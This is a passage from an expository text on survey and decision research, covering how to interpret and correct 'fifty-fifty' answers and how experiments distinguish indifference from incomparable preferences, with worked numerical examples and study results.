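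People who typed their answers gave exactly 50 in 13 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent on the plain line and 1 percent with the magnifier. Much of this drop is an artefact, because the lines recorded clicks to two decimal places, so someone who aimed for 50 and hit 50.37 was not counted. After rounding to whole numbers, the shares were 9 percent for the plain line and 8 percent for the magnifier, so the lines removed roughly a third of the 50s. The real reduction may be even smaller, since a person who aims for the middle can also land on 48.

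The lines reduced the 50s, but most correlations between the answers and health and behaviour stayed about the same, and a few improved. For example, the estimated chance of catching flu without a vaccination predicted who would get vaccinated in the next four months with a correlation of 0.38 on the plain line, against 0.27 for typed answers. If the lines had only made people who don't know click at random across the scale, the correlations should have weakened. Some people who would have typed 50 therefore probably had a rough idea, and the line helped them express it.

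### Correcting answers that researchers already have

Because a new scale can't correct data already collected, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, developed two procedures for adjusting answers to open questions. Each estimates how many people would have answered 50 on a numeric scale and then redistributes the excess over other numbers. They checked the procedures on their own data, then applied them to experts' judgements about groundwater pollution.

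Invented counts can illustrate such a correction. A survey collects 1,000 estimates, of which 230 are exactly 50. The researcher first needs to know how many people would answer 50 if nobody used it to mean "no idea". The neighbouring round numbers, 40 and 60, are a better guide than 49 and 51, which hardly anyone gives because people round. If 90 people answer 40 and 70 answer 60, one would expect about 80 to answer 50, so the surplus is 230 − 80 = 150.

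Let the 770 answers other than 50 have an average of 30. Together with the 80 expected 50s, they average

(770 × 30 + 80 × 50) / 850 = 31.9

which is the best guess at the average belief of people who have one. The result depends on what the researcher does with the 50s:

| Treatment of the 230 answers at 50 | Average of all remaining answers |
|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 34.6 |
| Delete all of them | 30.0 |
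| Delete the surplus of 150 | 31.9 |
| Spread the surplus evenly from 0 to 100 | 34.6 |
| Spread the surplus in proportion to the other 850 answers | 31.9 |

Keeping every 50 treats 150 people who have no estimate as if they believed the chance was one in two, which pulls the average up towards 50. Deleting every 50 also removes the 80 people who do believe it, which pushes the average too far down. If the other answers averaged 50, neither mistake would change the average, but both would still distort the spread, making the public look too united if the 50s were kept and too divided if they were deleted.

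Spreading the surplus evenly from 0 to 100 leaves the average at 34.6, because the spread answers still average 50. There is some evidence for an even spread in the 2002 comparisons. According to Bruine de Bruin and Carman, these suggest that people who write a non-numerical 50 in an open question would pick any number in the range if they saw a scale. But this only predicts how people would answer. They still have no belief to average, so a researcher who wants the average belief would do better to leave the surplus out.

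The estimate of 80 is also open to doubt. It assumes that, apart from the phrase "fifty-fifty", 50 is no more attractive than 40 or 60. But someone who thinks only in quarters and believes the chance is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent will also answer 50. That belief is vague, but it rules out a chance of 5 percent. The subtraction also shows only how many answers are surplus, which is 65 percent of the 50s in the example, and not which respondents gave them.

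### Checking a 50 against the same person's other answers

*What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) presents a way to judge individual answers. It uses a telephone survey from 1999 to 2001 that asked Americans to imagine investing $1,000 in a stock fund for a year. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest amounts the investment could be worth at the end. A computer used the midpoint of these amounts to select four sums from a fixed table, and the interviewer asked for the chance that the investment would be worth more than each sum.

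For instance, a respondent who says the investment will be worth at least $600 and at most $1,100 has a midpoint of $850, and the first sum from the table is $500. She should therefore be almost certain that the investment will be worth more than $500. If she answers 50 percent, she evidently isn't using the same beliefs for both questions.

To put a number on this, Gouret compares her answer Q with the probability P that her earlier answers imply:

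d = |P − Q|

People may use "lowest possible" loosely, so he allows a chance of up to 10 percent that the value will be at or below the lowest amount. P then lies between 90 and 100 percent, and an answer of 50 is at least 40 percentage points away. He calls an answer *uninformative* if d is certain to be 40 or more, and *broadly informative* if d is certain to be 10 or less. An answer of 95 is broadly informative because d is at most 5.

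The check fails when the first sum lies between the respondent's lowest and highest amounts. For example, a man whose amounts are $950 and $1,250 is asked for the chance that the investment will exceed $1,000. Without further assumptions about how he spreads his beliefs over that range, P could be anything from 0 to 100, so Gouret leaves the answer unclassified. For 72 percent of the 1,231 respondents, however, the first sum was outside the range, usually below it.

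In the three rounds of the survey, between 55 and 70 percent of the answers of 50 were uninformative (56 of 80, 44 of 66 and 50 of 90). These are minimum figures, because the unclassified 50s may include more. A later American survey of people over age 50 asked those who put the chance of a stock market rise at 50 percent whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were just unsure. Of 3,399 people, a similar share, 62 percent, said they were unsure.

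The method can show that a 50 is uninformative but never that it is informative. If the first sum is outside the respondent's range, a 50 is automatically at least 40 points off, and if the sum is inside, the 50 remains unclassified. The method also can't separate not knowing from satisficing. As Gouret says, a respondent may be this inconsistent because she lacks relevant information or because she doesn't want to make an effort.

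The method also identifies uninformative answers other than 50. These made up between 35 and 40 percent of all uninformative answers, and most were multiples of ten, such as 20 or 30. For the first round, Gouret calculated each respondent's expected return and perceived risk and measured how closely the two were related. Risk explained 11 percent of the variation in expected returns when all the classifiable respondents were included, 43 percent when he dropped the uninformative 50s, and more than 60 percent when he also dropped the other uninformative answers. Some of the improvement may come from the bell curve he fitted to each person's answers, but a researcher who drops only the 50s will still leave many uninformative answers in the data.

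In *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (2016), Gouret applied the idea to two more questions from the same survey, on future income and on Social Security, the American public pension. Again, more than half of the fifty-fifty answers were far too imprecise to take at face value. Younger people were more likely to give such an answer about their pension at 70, which makes sense because it was decades away.

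### Rounding and cognitive uncertainty

A respondent who answers 50 may be rounding an estimate rather than signaling that she has no idea. She may mean 49.6, or only "somewhere in the middle". Her other answers can help show how much she rounds. If she has answered 37, 62 and 4 to similar questions, her 50 is probably a real estimate, but if she has only ever answered 0, 50 and 100, it could mean almost anything.

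*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2017) develops this approach with data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. It uses each person's answers across many questions and several years to put bounds on how coarsely that person rounds. Only about 5 percent of respondents gave finer answers in the middle of the scale than near the ends. Rounding also varied by subject, so someone who answers precisely about their health may not do so about the economy. Gouret criticizes an earlier method of this type, by Manski and Molinari, for treating a multiple of ten as accurate to within five points, because many of the multiples of ten in his data were much vaguer.

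More recent research has also looked at people who have some idea of the answer but don't trust it. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call this *cognitive uncertainty*, meaning a person's doubt about whether her own answer or decision is the right one. They measure it by asking people how sure they are, and find that less certain people react less to the actual probabilities, so that their answers drift towards the middle. A simple way to write this down is

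answer = λ × estimate + (1 − λ) × 50

where λ is 1 for someone who fully trusts her estimate and 0 for someone who ignores it. With λ at one half, an estimate of 10 percent becomes an answer of 30, and an estimate of 90 becomes 70.

Researchers can tell this pull from a default by changing the event. A person with λ at one half will give different answers for a healthy 30-year-old's risk of dying and a sick 80-year-old's, but her answers will differ only half as much as her estimates do. If she answers 30, that number is still partly the product of not knowing, and a correction applied only to the spike at 50 will leave it unchanged.

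*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) may show a pull of this kind. People in the United Kingdom greatly overestimated the risk of dying from an infection. Many put it at 5 to 20 percent for a person with no risk factors, and above 50 percent for people at higher risk. The paper suggests that an average risk may "feel like" 50 percent, or like the middle of a slider, and some participants' written comments support this. The answers rose with the risk, so people were not just writing 50. But a pull towards 50 cannot lift a lower estimate above 50, so at least the highest answers need another explanation, such as fear of a new disease or heavy news coverage.

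### What people say they meant

When people are asked to explain an answer, their explanation can also be inaccurate. A respondent who chose the middle to save effort may say "I don't really have an opinion" to avoid further questions. The finding on political interest does not exclude this. Sturgis and colleagues compared people who revealed their lack of opinion only in the follow-up with people who said "don't know" at once. If some of the first group had a view but were avoiding the effort of stating it, they too would probably be more interested in politics than people who really had none. Embarrassment can produce the opposite error, since someone who hid their ignorance from the interviewer in the first answer may hide it again in the follow-up.

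The wording of the explanations also matters. The follow-up in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* offered both "I actually have no idea about the chances" and "no one can know the chances". Someone about to toss a fair coin knows that the chance of heads is 50 percent, but might still agree that no one can know how it will land. Respondents with weaker number skills chose "no one can know" for about 64 percent of the answers they explained, while other respondents chose it for 51 percent. Only a small minority of all answers were 50s, so most people who chose this explanation must have been explaining some other number. Their choice may reflect a general attitude to predicting illness and death more than ignorance about a particular risk.

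Asking the follow-up question only of people who gave a middle or fifty-fifty answer is also a mistake. People who guessed "agree" or "30 percent" then have no chance to say so, which makes guessing look more common in the middle than on the rest of the scale. Bruine de Bruin and Carman avoided this for some of their questions by asking everyone.

Open questions avoid suggesting an explanation to respondents. Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson (2019), in *Reasons for Choosing the Midpoint in Response Scales*, used them to study why people choose the middle of a scale from "very good" to "very bad". Researchers then have to interpret the replies, which may not fit any category. *I have to pick a percentage now* looks at how people reduce subtle and even contradictory ideas to moderate answers. These people may have no single meaning to report.

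In the British follow-up about the European Commission, three respondents rejected both ready-made explanations and instead spoke of a balance between good and bad, or said it depended on the issue. The coders counted them as neutral. These respondents may have felt that the good and the bad cancelled out exactly, or they may have been unable to weigh one against the other, but nobody asked them which.

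## Indifference and the inability to compare

People who say that the good and the bad balance out may be indifferent between the options or unable to compare them. Asking which they mean only helps if they make that distinction themselves, and people say "it's a toss-up" in both cases. Philosophers and economists have therefore looked for a difference in how the two groups choose. The best-known difference appears when one of the options becomes slightly better.

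### The small-improvement test

Suppose a foundation lets a donor direct a $1,000 grant to either a food bank (x) or an animal shelter (y), and she says she has no preference. The foundation then raises the food bank grant to $1,010 (x+) and leaves the shelter grant at $1,000. If she valued the original grants equally, the extra $10 should make her prefer x+, so if she still has no preference, she did not value them equally.

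The argument assumes that x ~ y, that x+ ≻ x, and that her preferences are transitive. It then takes three steps:

1. She holds x+ to be at least as good as x, and x to be at least as good as y, so by transitivity x+ ≽ y.
2. If y ≽ x+ were also true, then x ≽ y and y ≽ x+ would together give x ≽ x+, which contradicts x+ ≻ x.
3. So x+ ≽ y holds and y ≽ x+ does not, which is what x+ ≻ y means.

A donor who does not prefer x+ to y therefore violates one of the three assumptions. If she prefers the bigger food bank grant to the smaller one, and her preferences are transitive, then x ~ y is false. Since she prefers neither x nor y, the two must be incomparable for her.

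To see how this can happen, suppose the donor cares about two things, how much suffering the money relieves and how neglected the cause is. The food bank scores 70 for relief and 50 for neglect, and the shelter scores 50 and 70. If she gives the two considerations equal weight, both charities average 60, and adding one point to each of the food bank's scores puts it ahead. But if she has never settled how much each consideration counts, and prefers a charity only when it does better on both, she still can't rank the two, because the improved food bank scores 71 and 51 and is still behind on neglect. She will prefer the food bank only once its neglect score has risen by more than 20 points.

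The classic philosophical case is Joseph Raz's choice between law and the clarinet. A slightly higher salary makes the legal career better than it was, but few people who were torn between the two careers would find that the raise decided it for them. So the careers were not equally good before the raise. The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees, but denies that the careers are incomparable. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The test can't show which view is right, because on both views the small raise leaves the person undecided.

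How much the argument proves depends on what one assumes about rational preferences. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which a strong and a weak version of the argument reveal incomplete preferences. They also find that neither version need rule out rational choice. For example, a donor who can't rank x+ and y can still sensibly refuse x, because x+ is better than x.

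When people don't know the options, a small improvement to one of them may or may not settle their choice. A diner who can't read the menu may treat two dishes as equally promising, and then a dollar off one of them will make her choose it. But she may instead feel unable to judge either dish, and then the discount won't settle her choice.

### When indifference is thick

The main objection is that people may not notice small differences, as in the row of coffee cups that differ by a grain of sugar. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce used a row like this in 1956 to argue that indifference can cover a range of values. In his model, the *semiorder*, each option has a value u, and a person prefers x to y only if

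u(x) > u(y) + δ

where δ is a threshold. If neither option beats the other by more than δ, she is indifferent. Economists call this *thick* indifference.

Suppose δ is 5, and the donor values the food bank at 60 and the shelter at 62. She calls them equal. If the food bank then improves by 6 points, to 66, she notices the improvement because it is larger than δ. But 66 is only 4 above the shelter's 62, so she still calls the two charities equal. She looks like someone who can't compare them, although she values both on a single scale.

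A bigger improvement solves this problem. At worst, the food bank starts a full threshold behind the shelter and has to finish more than a threshold ahead, so the improvement must exceed 2δ, or 10 points here. If the researcher instead improves each option in turn, asking about x+ against y and then about x against y+, the improvement only has to exceed δ. Whichever option was at least as good at the start ends up more than δ ahead when it is improved, so at least one of the two questions will produce a preference. In the example, adding 6 points to the shelter takes it to 68, 8 above the unimproved food bank.

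The improvement can also be too big. The donor with two unsettled considerations needed more than 20 points before she could rank the charities. If the two examples share a scale, improving each charity in turn by between 5 and 20 points will distinguish her from the donor with thick indifference, who will prefer whichever charity is improved. An improvement of 2 points is too small to give either donor a preference, while one of 30 points is enough to give both of them one. Researchers do not know these limits in advance, so it makes sense to try several sizes.

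Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, measured what people do when differences are hard to see. They showed 113 people pairs of lines on a screen, one line at a time, and paid them more for choosing a longer line. The longer line was always 240 pixels, and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. Everyone knew that one line was longer. Each person saw each pair five times with two possible answers and five times with a third, indifference, which left the choice to a computerised coin flip.

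| Difference in length | Chose the longer line when they had to pick one | Declared indifference when they could |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 50% | 19% |
| 5 pixels | 69% | 15% |
| 11 pixels | 85% | 11% |
| 20 pixels | 96% | 6% |
| 30 pixels | 99% | 2% |

When two lines differed by one pixel, people who had to pick one did no better than chance. Yet when people could declare indifference, they did so less than a fifth of the time, and otherwise presumably guessed. In 518 cases, a person declared indifference at least once over the five showings of a pair, but they did so all five times in only three of those cases. Someone with a fixed threshold should give the same answer to the same pair every time. So a single declaration of indifference, or a single failure to declare it, is weak evidence about where someone's threshold lies.

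The results give a rough idea of what size of improvement is useful. With these lines, an improvement of one or two pixels would reveal almost nothing, but nearly everyone could see a difference of 20 pixels, about 8 percent of the length. If many people stayed undecided after an improvement that easy to see, poor perception would be an unlikely explanation. A few such answers should still be expected, since 6 percent declared indifference even at 20 pixels. Some of those answers may have had more to do with the coin than with the lines, because indifference was associated with risk aversion and with beliefs about how favourable the coin flip was.

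When a survey describes its options in words and numbers, the researcher can check the size of the improvement by asking people to choose between x+ and x. People will see that $1,010 is more than $1,000. But a donor's impression of the two charities may be too rough for an extra $10 to affect the choice between them, so $100 would be a better test.

### A criterion based on choices

In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a way to tell indifference from indecisiveness using only people's choices. Roughly, a person is indifferent between two options if they are interchangeable to her, so that swapping one for the other never affects what else she would take. She is indecisive if she would take either one when offered just the two, but treats them differently when each is offered alongside some third option.

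Suppose the donor would accept either $1,000 for the food bank or $1,000 for the shelter. She accepts only the larger grant when choosing between $1,000 and $1,010 for the food bank, but she would accept either $1,010 for the food bank or $1,000 for the shelter. The larger food bank grant rules out the smaller one but not the shelter's, so the two original grants were not interchangeable. This is the small-improvement test expressed as choices from menus, but the third option doesn't have to be a larger version of one of the original grants. It could be a grant to a hospital, if she would always choose it over the food bank's grant but couldn't rank it against the shelter's.

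Thick indifference produces the same choices. The donor with a threshold of 5 also takes x+ over x and accepts either x+ or y, so she would count as indecisive under the criterion. The criterion also requires the researcher to know *every* option a person would be willing to take from a menu, but an ordinary choice reveals only one.

### Letting people choose several options

An experiment can collect this information by letting people tick more than one option. Gerasimou (2021) did this in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, with 138 participants and six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. Participants saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs and ticked as many pairs as they liked. At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person. Those who had ticked only some of the pairs on it made a final choice, and lost part of their cash payment if they chose a pair they had not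 ticked. Those who had ticked every pair received one at random and kept all their cash.

These rules discourage people with a clear preference from ticking every pair, because chance might then give them the worse one. Someone who is indifferent between all the pairs neither loses nor gains by ticking them all, so the design gives her no incentive to report her indifference.

Participants ticked both options in 16 percent of the two-option menus. To check whether each person's 50 answers were consistent, Gerasimou calculated how many he would have to delete for the rest to match a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed. The number was 15 or fewer for 100 people and at least 25 for all 10,000 simulated participants who answered at random. For 83 of those 100 people, the best-fitting rankings contained at least one tie.

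We can read these ties as indifference only if we assume that people have complete preferences. A person who can't compare a bookshop card with a restaurant card may tick both and be happy to let chance decide. The good fit of the rankings is some evidence against this, since incomparable options should often fail to behave like ties when a third option is added. But a limit of 15 deletions is generous, and the deleted answers may include those that would reveal indecisiveness. Three other participants ticked everything on every menu, and Gerasimou excluded them because such answers contain no information about preferences. They may have been indifferent between the options in all six pairs, but they would have given the same answers if they had ticked everything by default.

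### Paying to postpone

Someone who values two options equally has no reason to pay for more time to choose. In a 2006 working paper, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people choose between a gamble and a sure amount of money or postpone the choice to a later session. People postponed even when it cost them a little, which Danan and Ziegelmeyer took as a sign of indecisiveness rather than indifference.

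Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, point out that this reading assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a desire for flexibility. But someone with complete preferences may pay to keep their options open because they expect to be richer or more cautious next week, and someone who can't compare the options may see no point in paying because they expect to be just as undecided then.

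In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues used real goods and held the final choice in the same session, so people's circumstances had little time to change. Participants chose from menus of up to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset every time, and the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". The computer later drew one menu for each person to make a final choice from, and one participant in four won the headset they chose. In the second of two experiments, winners who had postponed at that menu lost 50p, and winners who had picked a headset but then changed their minds lost £6.

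In the first experiment, people could try out the headsets before the final choice, so someone who postponed may have done so to learn more about them. That would suggest they didn't yet know which headset they preferred. In the second experiment, people learned nothing new between postponing and the final choice, so those who postponed were either unable to compare the headsets or avoiding the work of choosing.

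The cost of postponing was probably too low to discourage the second group. Someone who postponed at one of the 26 menus paid 50p only if the computer drew that menu and she also won, so her expected loss was 50/(26 × 4), or about half a penny. Even someone who could make a difficult comparison might pay that much to skip it.

People who could postpone generally chose more consistently among the headsets than people who had to choose. Those who postponed scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, and in the group that had to choose, indecisive people were more often inconsistent. For most people who postponed, a model in which people postpone unless one option beats all the others explained their behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation did. These results fit incomplete preferences. But people who postponed difficult choices of any kind, including near ties, would also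 look more consistent in the choices they did make, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that postponing alone can't identify incompleteness.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl's own experiment relies on how often people declare a tie, rather than on payments for delay. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour, say red, from one of two urns. Urn A held 100 balls in a known mixture, and urn B held 100 red and black balls in a mixture that no one in the room knew. Each person made 21 decisions, over which the number of red balls in urn A fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five while urn B stayed the same. In each decision, participants could also answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose the urn.

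Suppose a participant regards urn B as equivalent to a 42 percent chance of winning. She should choose urn A when it holds at least 45 red balls and urn B when A holds 40 or fewer, and never declare a tie. If she regards urn B as equivalent to exactly 40 percent, she may declare one tie. A participant who assigns urn B a single value should never declare more than one.

Yet 48 percent of the 35 participants in the analysis did, and more than a third declared at least three. The analysis left out another 20 people who had made plainly inferior choices at the ends of the list, such as turning down a certain win, but including them gave similar results. To test whether thick indifference was responsible, Cettolin and Riedl replaced urn B with a sure payment of €7.50 for a new group. If people can't tell similar values apart, this group should also have declared several ties, but 90 percent declared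 at most one.

A third group again chose between the two urns, but urn B now paid €20. When both urns pay €15, someone who believes that urn B's chance of winning is somewhere between 33 and 47 percent can't rank them if urn A offers 35, 40 or 45 percent. If urn B pays €20 and she values money in proportion to its amount, both ends of the range rise by a third, to 44 and 63 percent. As expected, people left the choice to chance significantly more often when urn A offered 55 or 60 percent. The total number of ties also rose, from 2.1 to 2.6 per person, but that difference could have been luck.

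These people said they were indifferent, but their pattern of answers suggests that most were not. The pattern fits a lack of information better than it fits a conflict between values, since counting the balls in urn B would have settled every comparison.

Cettolin and Riedl's interpretation also requires that people don't prefer mixing. A person with complete preferences may still like a coin flip between the urns better than either urn, for instance as a hedge. In the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl therefore added a task to separate incomplete preferences from complete preferences that favour mixing. They found that some people randomised because they couldn't rank the urns and others because they liked to randomise.

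### Offering two different even answers

All these experiments infer incomparability indirectly, from signs such as a delay or a coin flip. A more direct approach is to give people one answer for equal value and another for being unable to rank. But if someone says she can't rank two gambles and the experimenter has to pay out one of them, another person or a procedure must choose for her, and she may answer with that in mind.

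Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided this problem by never paying participants according to the choices they made. They asked 501 people to compare gambles whose payoff depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 in one case and $11 in the other. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank both equally, or say they did not know how to rank them. An algorithm used these answers to estimate what kinds of gamble each person liked, and any bonus came from a different pair of gambles. Participants knew that a "don't know" would not enter the estimate, whereas guessing would make the estimate of their tastes less accurate.

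The algorithm kept two lists of gambles, one presumably better than a fixed reference gamble and the other presumably worse. If a participant preferred some gamble to the reference, the algorithm added to the better list a version of it that paid at least $1 more in both cases. A "don't know" changed neither list. To determine the payment, the computer picked one of the lists at random. The participant received a gamble from the better list if that list was picked, and the reference gamble otherwise.

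The results are only meaningful if people trusted this procedure and did not try to exploit it. Someone who believed that the better list already contained excellent gambles, for instance, could exploit it by not reporting preferences that would replace them. There is little sign of either distrust or exploitation. Of those who never used "don't know", 92 percent said it was because they always preferred one of the gambles, and fewer than 1 percent said they distrusted the algorithm. The 27 percent of participants who clicked to read more about the algorithm were about ten percentage points more likely to say "don't know" at some point.

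Of the participants, 39 percent said at least once that they did not know how to rank two gambles. Participants gave this answer in only 2 to 3 percent of all comparisons, and called the gambles equal in about 5 percent. Those who ever answered "don't know" did so 3.3 times on average in 50 questions, and at most 14 times.

Other methods have produced very different figures. Nielsen and Rigotti list studies in which 35 percent of people paid to postpone a choice, between 50 and 75 percent randomised in a way that suggested imprecise preferences, and 87 percent said they were unsure somewhere in a list of choices. So the measured share of people with incomplete preferences depends heavily on what a researcher counts as a sign of them. Nielsen and Rigotti's method finds only people who *know* that they can't rank the options and haven't adopted a rule of thumb for choosing between them.

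### Comparing a gamble with itself

To check whether people used "equal" and "don't know" as intended, Nielsen and Rigotti included questions in which both gambles were the same. For the two gambles they tested this way, 92 and 93 percent of people correctly answered "equal". This shows that most people did not confuse "equal" with "don't know", and that few chose one gamble without looking at both.

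"Don't know" has no equally simple control, because no pair of options is incomparable for everyone. Nielsen and Rigotti instead asked 200 new participants about gambles in which x and y stood for unknown amounts between $0 and $20.

| Comparison | Preferred one | Equal | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 or $x, against $14 or $x | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| $14 or $x, against $8 or $x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
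| $14 or $x, against $14 or $y | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| A complicated pair with formulas in x and y | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Another complicated pair | 39% | 11% | 51% |

People said "don't know" when the ranking depended on the unknown amounts, and 76 percent of them used the answer at least once. Missing information that didn't affect the ranking, as in the top two rows, did not lead them to say it. A general reluctance to admit indecision therefore can't explain the low figure in the main experiment.

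But these pairs test a different kind of indecision. In the last pair, both gambles pay $5 in one case. In the other case, the first pays 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1) and the second pays 8 − y + 3x − (2 × 3), so the first pays more whenever y is less than 2x + 2. Someone who says "don't know" may lack the values of x and y, or may not want to do the algebra. Neither would mean that she can't weigh two things she cares about. The results show that people will use the "don't know" answer, but it can still mean that they don't know, are satisficing or find the options incomparable.

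The main experiment helps somewhat to separate these. If "don't know" answers came mostly from uncertainty about the word of the day, they should become rarer when people know the odds. Nielsen and Rigotti ran the experiment again with about 300 new participants, who saw cards marked "verb" or "not a verb" and so knew that the chance was one in three or one in two. Only 11 percent were unsure of the probability, compared with 46 percent before, but 37 percent still said at least once that they could not rank two gambles. Most of the indecision therefore seems to be about how much risk is worth taking.

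This need not conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's finding that people rarely declared more than one tie once they knew all the odds, because the two experiments measured different things. An occasional "don't know" in 50 questions would not have counted as repeated indecision in the urn experiment, and people who can't rank two options may still prefer choosing one themselves to leaving it to chance.

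People also said "don't know" about gambles that were further apart, on average, than those they declared equal. Nielsen and Rigotti measured the distance between two gambles by treating each one's two possible payments as coordinates. When people declared equality, the gambles were about $3 apart on average. When they said "don't know", the average was $6.41 for one reference gamble and $9.56 for the other. These gambles differed a lot, and typically each was better in one of the two cases, as one would expect if people could not settle the trade-off. People with thick indifference should instead hesitate mostly over gambles that are nearly alike.

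### What forced choice does to the answers

Each participant also answered the same questions without the options of saying they were indifferent or could not rank the pair. When people had stated a preference earlier, they reversed it in 15 percent of cases. Reversals were most common for pairs that other participants had said they could not rank. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals may reflect indecision that people are unaware of. On this reading, up to 94 percent of participants would have incomplete preferences, because that many reversed at least one choice.

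That figure is an upper limit and could be far too high. Someone with complete preferences whose attention wanders will also sometimes reverse a choice, most often on difficult pairs. As Nielsen and Rigotti say, their data can't separate this kind of noise from incompleteness.

Forced choices also violated transitivity more often. For example, some people chose one gamble over a second and the second over a third, but then chose the third over the first. Violations affected 4.1 percent of forced choices. When people could also give an even answer, violations affected 1.9 percent of the preferences they stated, or 3.6 percent if violations involving stated ties are included. Removing the even answers explains only part of the inconsistency, because only 30 percent of the violations under forced choice involved a pair that the person had earlier called equal or unrankable, compared with 23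 percent of the choices without a violation.

Changing the task in other ways can also reverse a preference. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes experiments by Amos Tversky and others that compared choosing with *matching*. In matching, the researcher leaves out one detail of an option, such as the salary of a job with a short commute, and asks what value would make that option and another equally good. People's matches and choices differ systematically, which suggests that some people had no clear preference before they were asked. Matching also works only if such a value exists, and someone who can't compare the options has to invent one.

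Response times did not clearly distinguish preference from equality or from an inability to compare. When all four answers were available, people took 8.8 seconds on average to state a preference, 10.1 seconds to declare equality and 11.0 seconds to say "don't know". Neither of the slower averages differed significantly from the first at the 5 percent level. Under forced choice, people took 7.4 seconds over pairs for which they had stated a preference, 6.8 seconds over those they had called equal and 7.9 seconds over those they had been unable to rank. These differences could also have been due to chance.

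Nielsen's undated CV at Caltech lists the study as a working paper. No later experiment appears to have combined its two even answers with a small improvement, although each method makes up for the other's weaknesses.

### Combining the control with an improvement

Default answers can look like incomparability in the small-improvement test, because someone who says "equal" to everything won't react to an improvement either. It helps to add two control questions, one comparing x with itself and the other comparing x+ with x. The table shows the expected answers if each improvement is larger than the threshold for thick indifference but too small to overcome incomparability.

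| Respondent | x against x | x+ against x | x against y | x+ against y, then x against y+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is exactly indifferent | equal | x+ | equal | improved option both times |
| Has thick indifference | equal | x+ | equal | improved option at least once |
| Cannot compare x and y | equal | x+ | can't rank | can't rank either time |
| Says "equal" by default | equal | equal | equal | equal both times |
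| Picks the first option by default | first | first | first | first both times |

In a hypothetical survey, 100 people say they have no preference between the food bank and the shelter, and 40 of them remain undecided after both improvements. If 7 of those 40 also fail to prefer $1,100 for the food bank to $1,000 for the food bank, their answers are weak evidence of how they compare the two charities. The other 33 do prefer the larger donation, so they don't answer "equal" to every question.

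Respondents who answer the easy questions properly may still be satisficing. Recognising two identical grants takes no more thought than passing an attention check, and anyone can see which of two sums for the same charity is larger. Comparing a food bank with a shelter takes much more work, and respondents may say "can't rank" to avoid it. Moving the harder questions to a later page, as in the effort test for satisficing, would help show whether this happens.

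## Repeated questions

Another way to examine an even answer is to ask the question again. A donor who clearly prefers the food bank should choose it every time, while one who picks at random should choose it about half the time. A donor who values the two charities equally has no reason to stick with either, so she may switch too. Asking again therefore shows whether an answer is stable, but it is harder to tell why an unstable answer changes.

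### People who change sides

The political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

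Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds, answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart. He concluded that some people have fixed opinions and repeat them, while others have no opinion and answer at random each time.

Suppose that 60 people out of 200 have fixed opinions and 140 flip coins. In the first two interviews, 60 + 70 = 130 people take the same side twice, which matches Converse's 13 in 20. The other 70, all coin flippers, change sides, and half of them (35) repeat their second answer in the third interview. Of the 130 who did not change, 60 + 35 = 95 give the same answer a third time. More than a third of the people who give the same answer all three times have no opinion.

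Converse checked his model this way, using correlations, which are 0 when one set of answers doesn't help predict another and 1 when the two match perfectly. On the question about power and housing, his model predicted that the 1958 and 1960 answers would have a correlation of 0.00 for people who had previously changed sides and 0.47 for those who had not. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted other questions less well, and Converse thought a few people had really changed their minds about those.

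Converse also considered whether the random group might have understood the question and been exactly torn. If so, a slightly different wording should tip them to one side, much as a small improvement tips someone who is indifferent. He found this explanation absurd, because a large group would have to be perfectly balanced while hardly anyone leaned 60 or 70 percent towards one side. He assumed that these people would keep answering at random under any plausible wording, but he had no data on other wordings.

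### Vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. In his view, people do have opinions, but vague questions and vague answer categories make them report those opinions inaccurately. In the simplest version of this idea, each answer is the person's opinion plus an error that is new in every interview. The correlation between two interviews is then

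variance of opinions / (variance of opinions + variance of errors)

and it is the same whether the interviews are two years apart or four. On the power and housing question, the correlation between 1956 and 1958 was 0.24, so the errors would have to vary about three times as much as the opinions. That is a lot of error, but Achen estimated its size for Converse's questions and concluded that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.

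Converse's test of people who had changed sides does little to decide between the two views, because the counts would be the same if all 200 people had a real leaning but the question was so vague that each answer matched it only 77.4 percent of the time. The chance of taking the same side twice would be 0.774² + 0.226² = 0.65, so 130 people would repeat themselves and 70 would change. A person who has given one answer each way is equally likely to have given them in either order, so her second answer doesn't help predict her third, and 35 of the 70 would repeat it. The chance of three identical answers would be 0.774³ + 0.226³ = 0.475, or 95 people.

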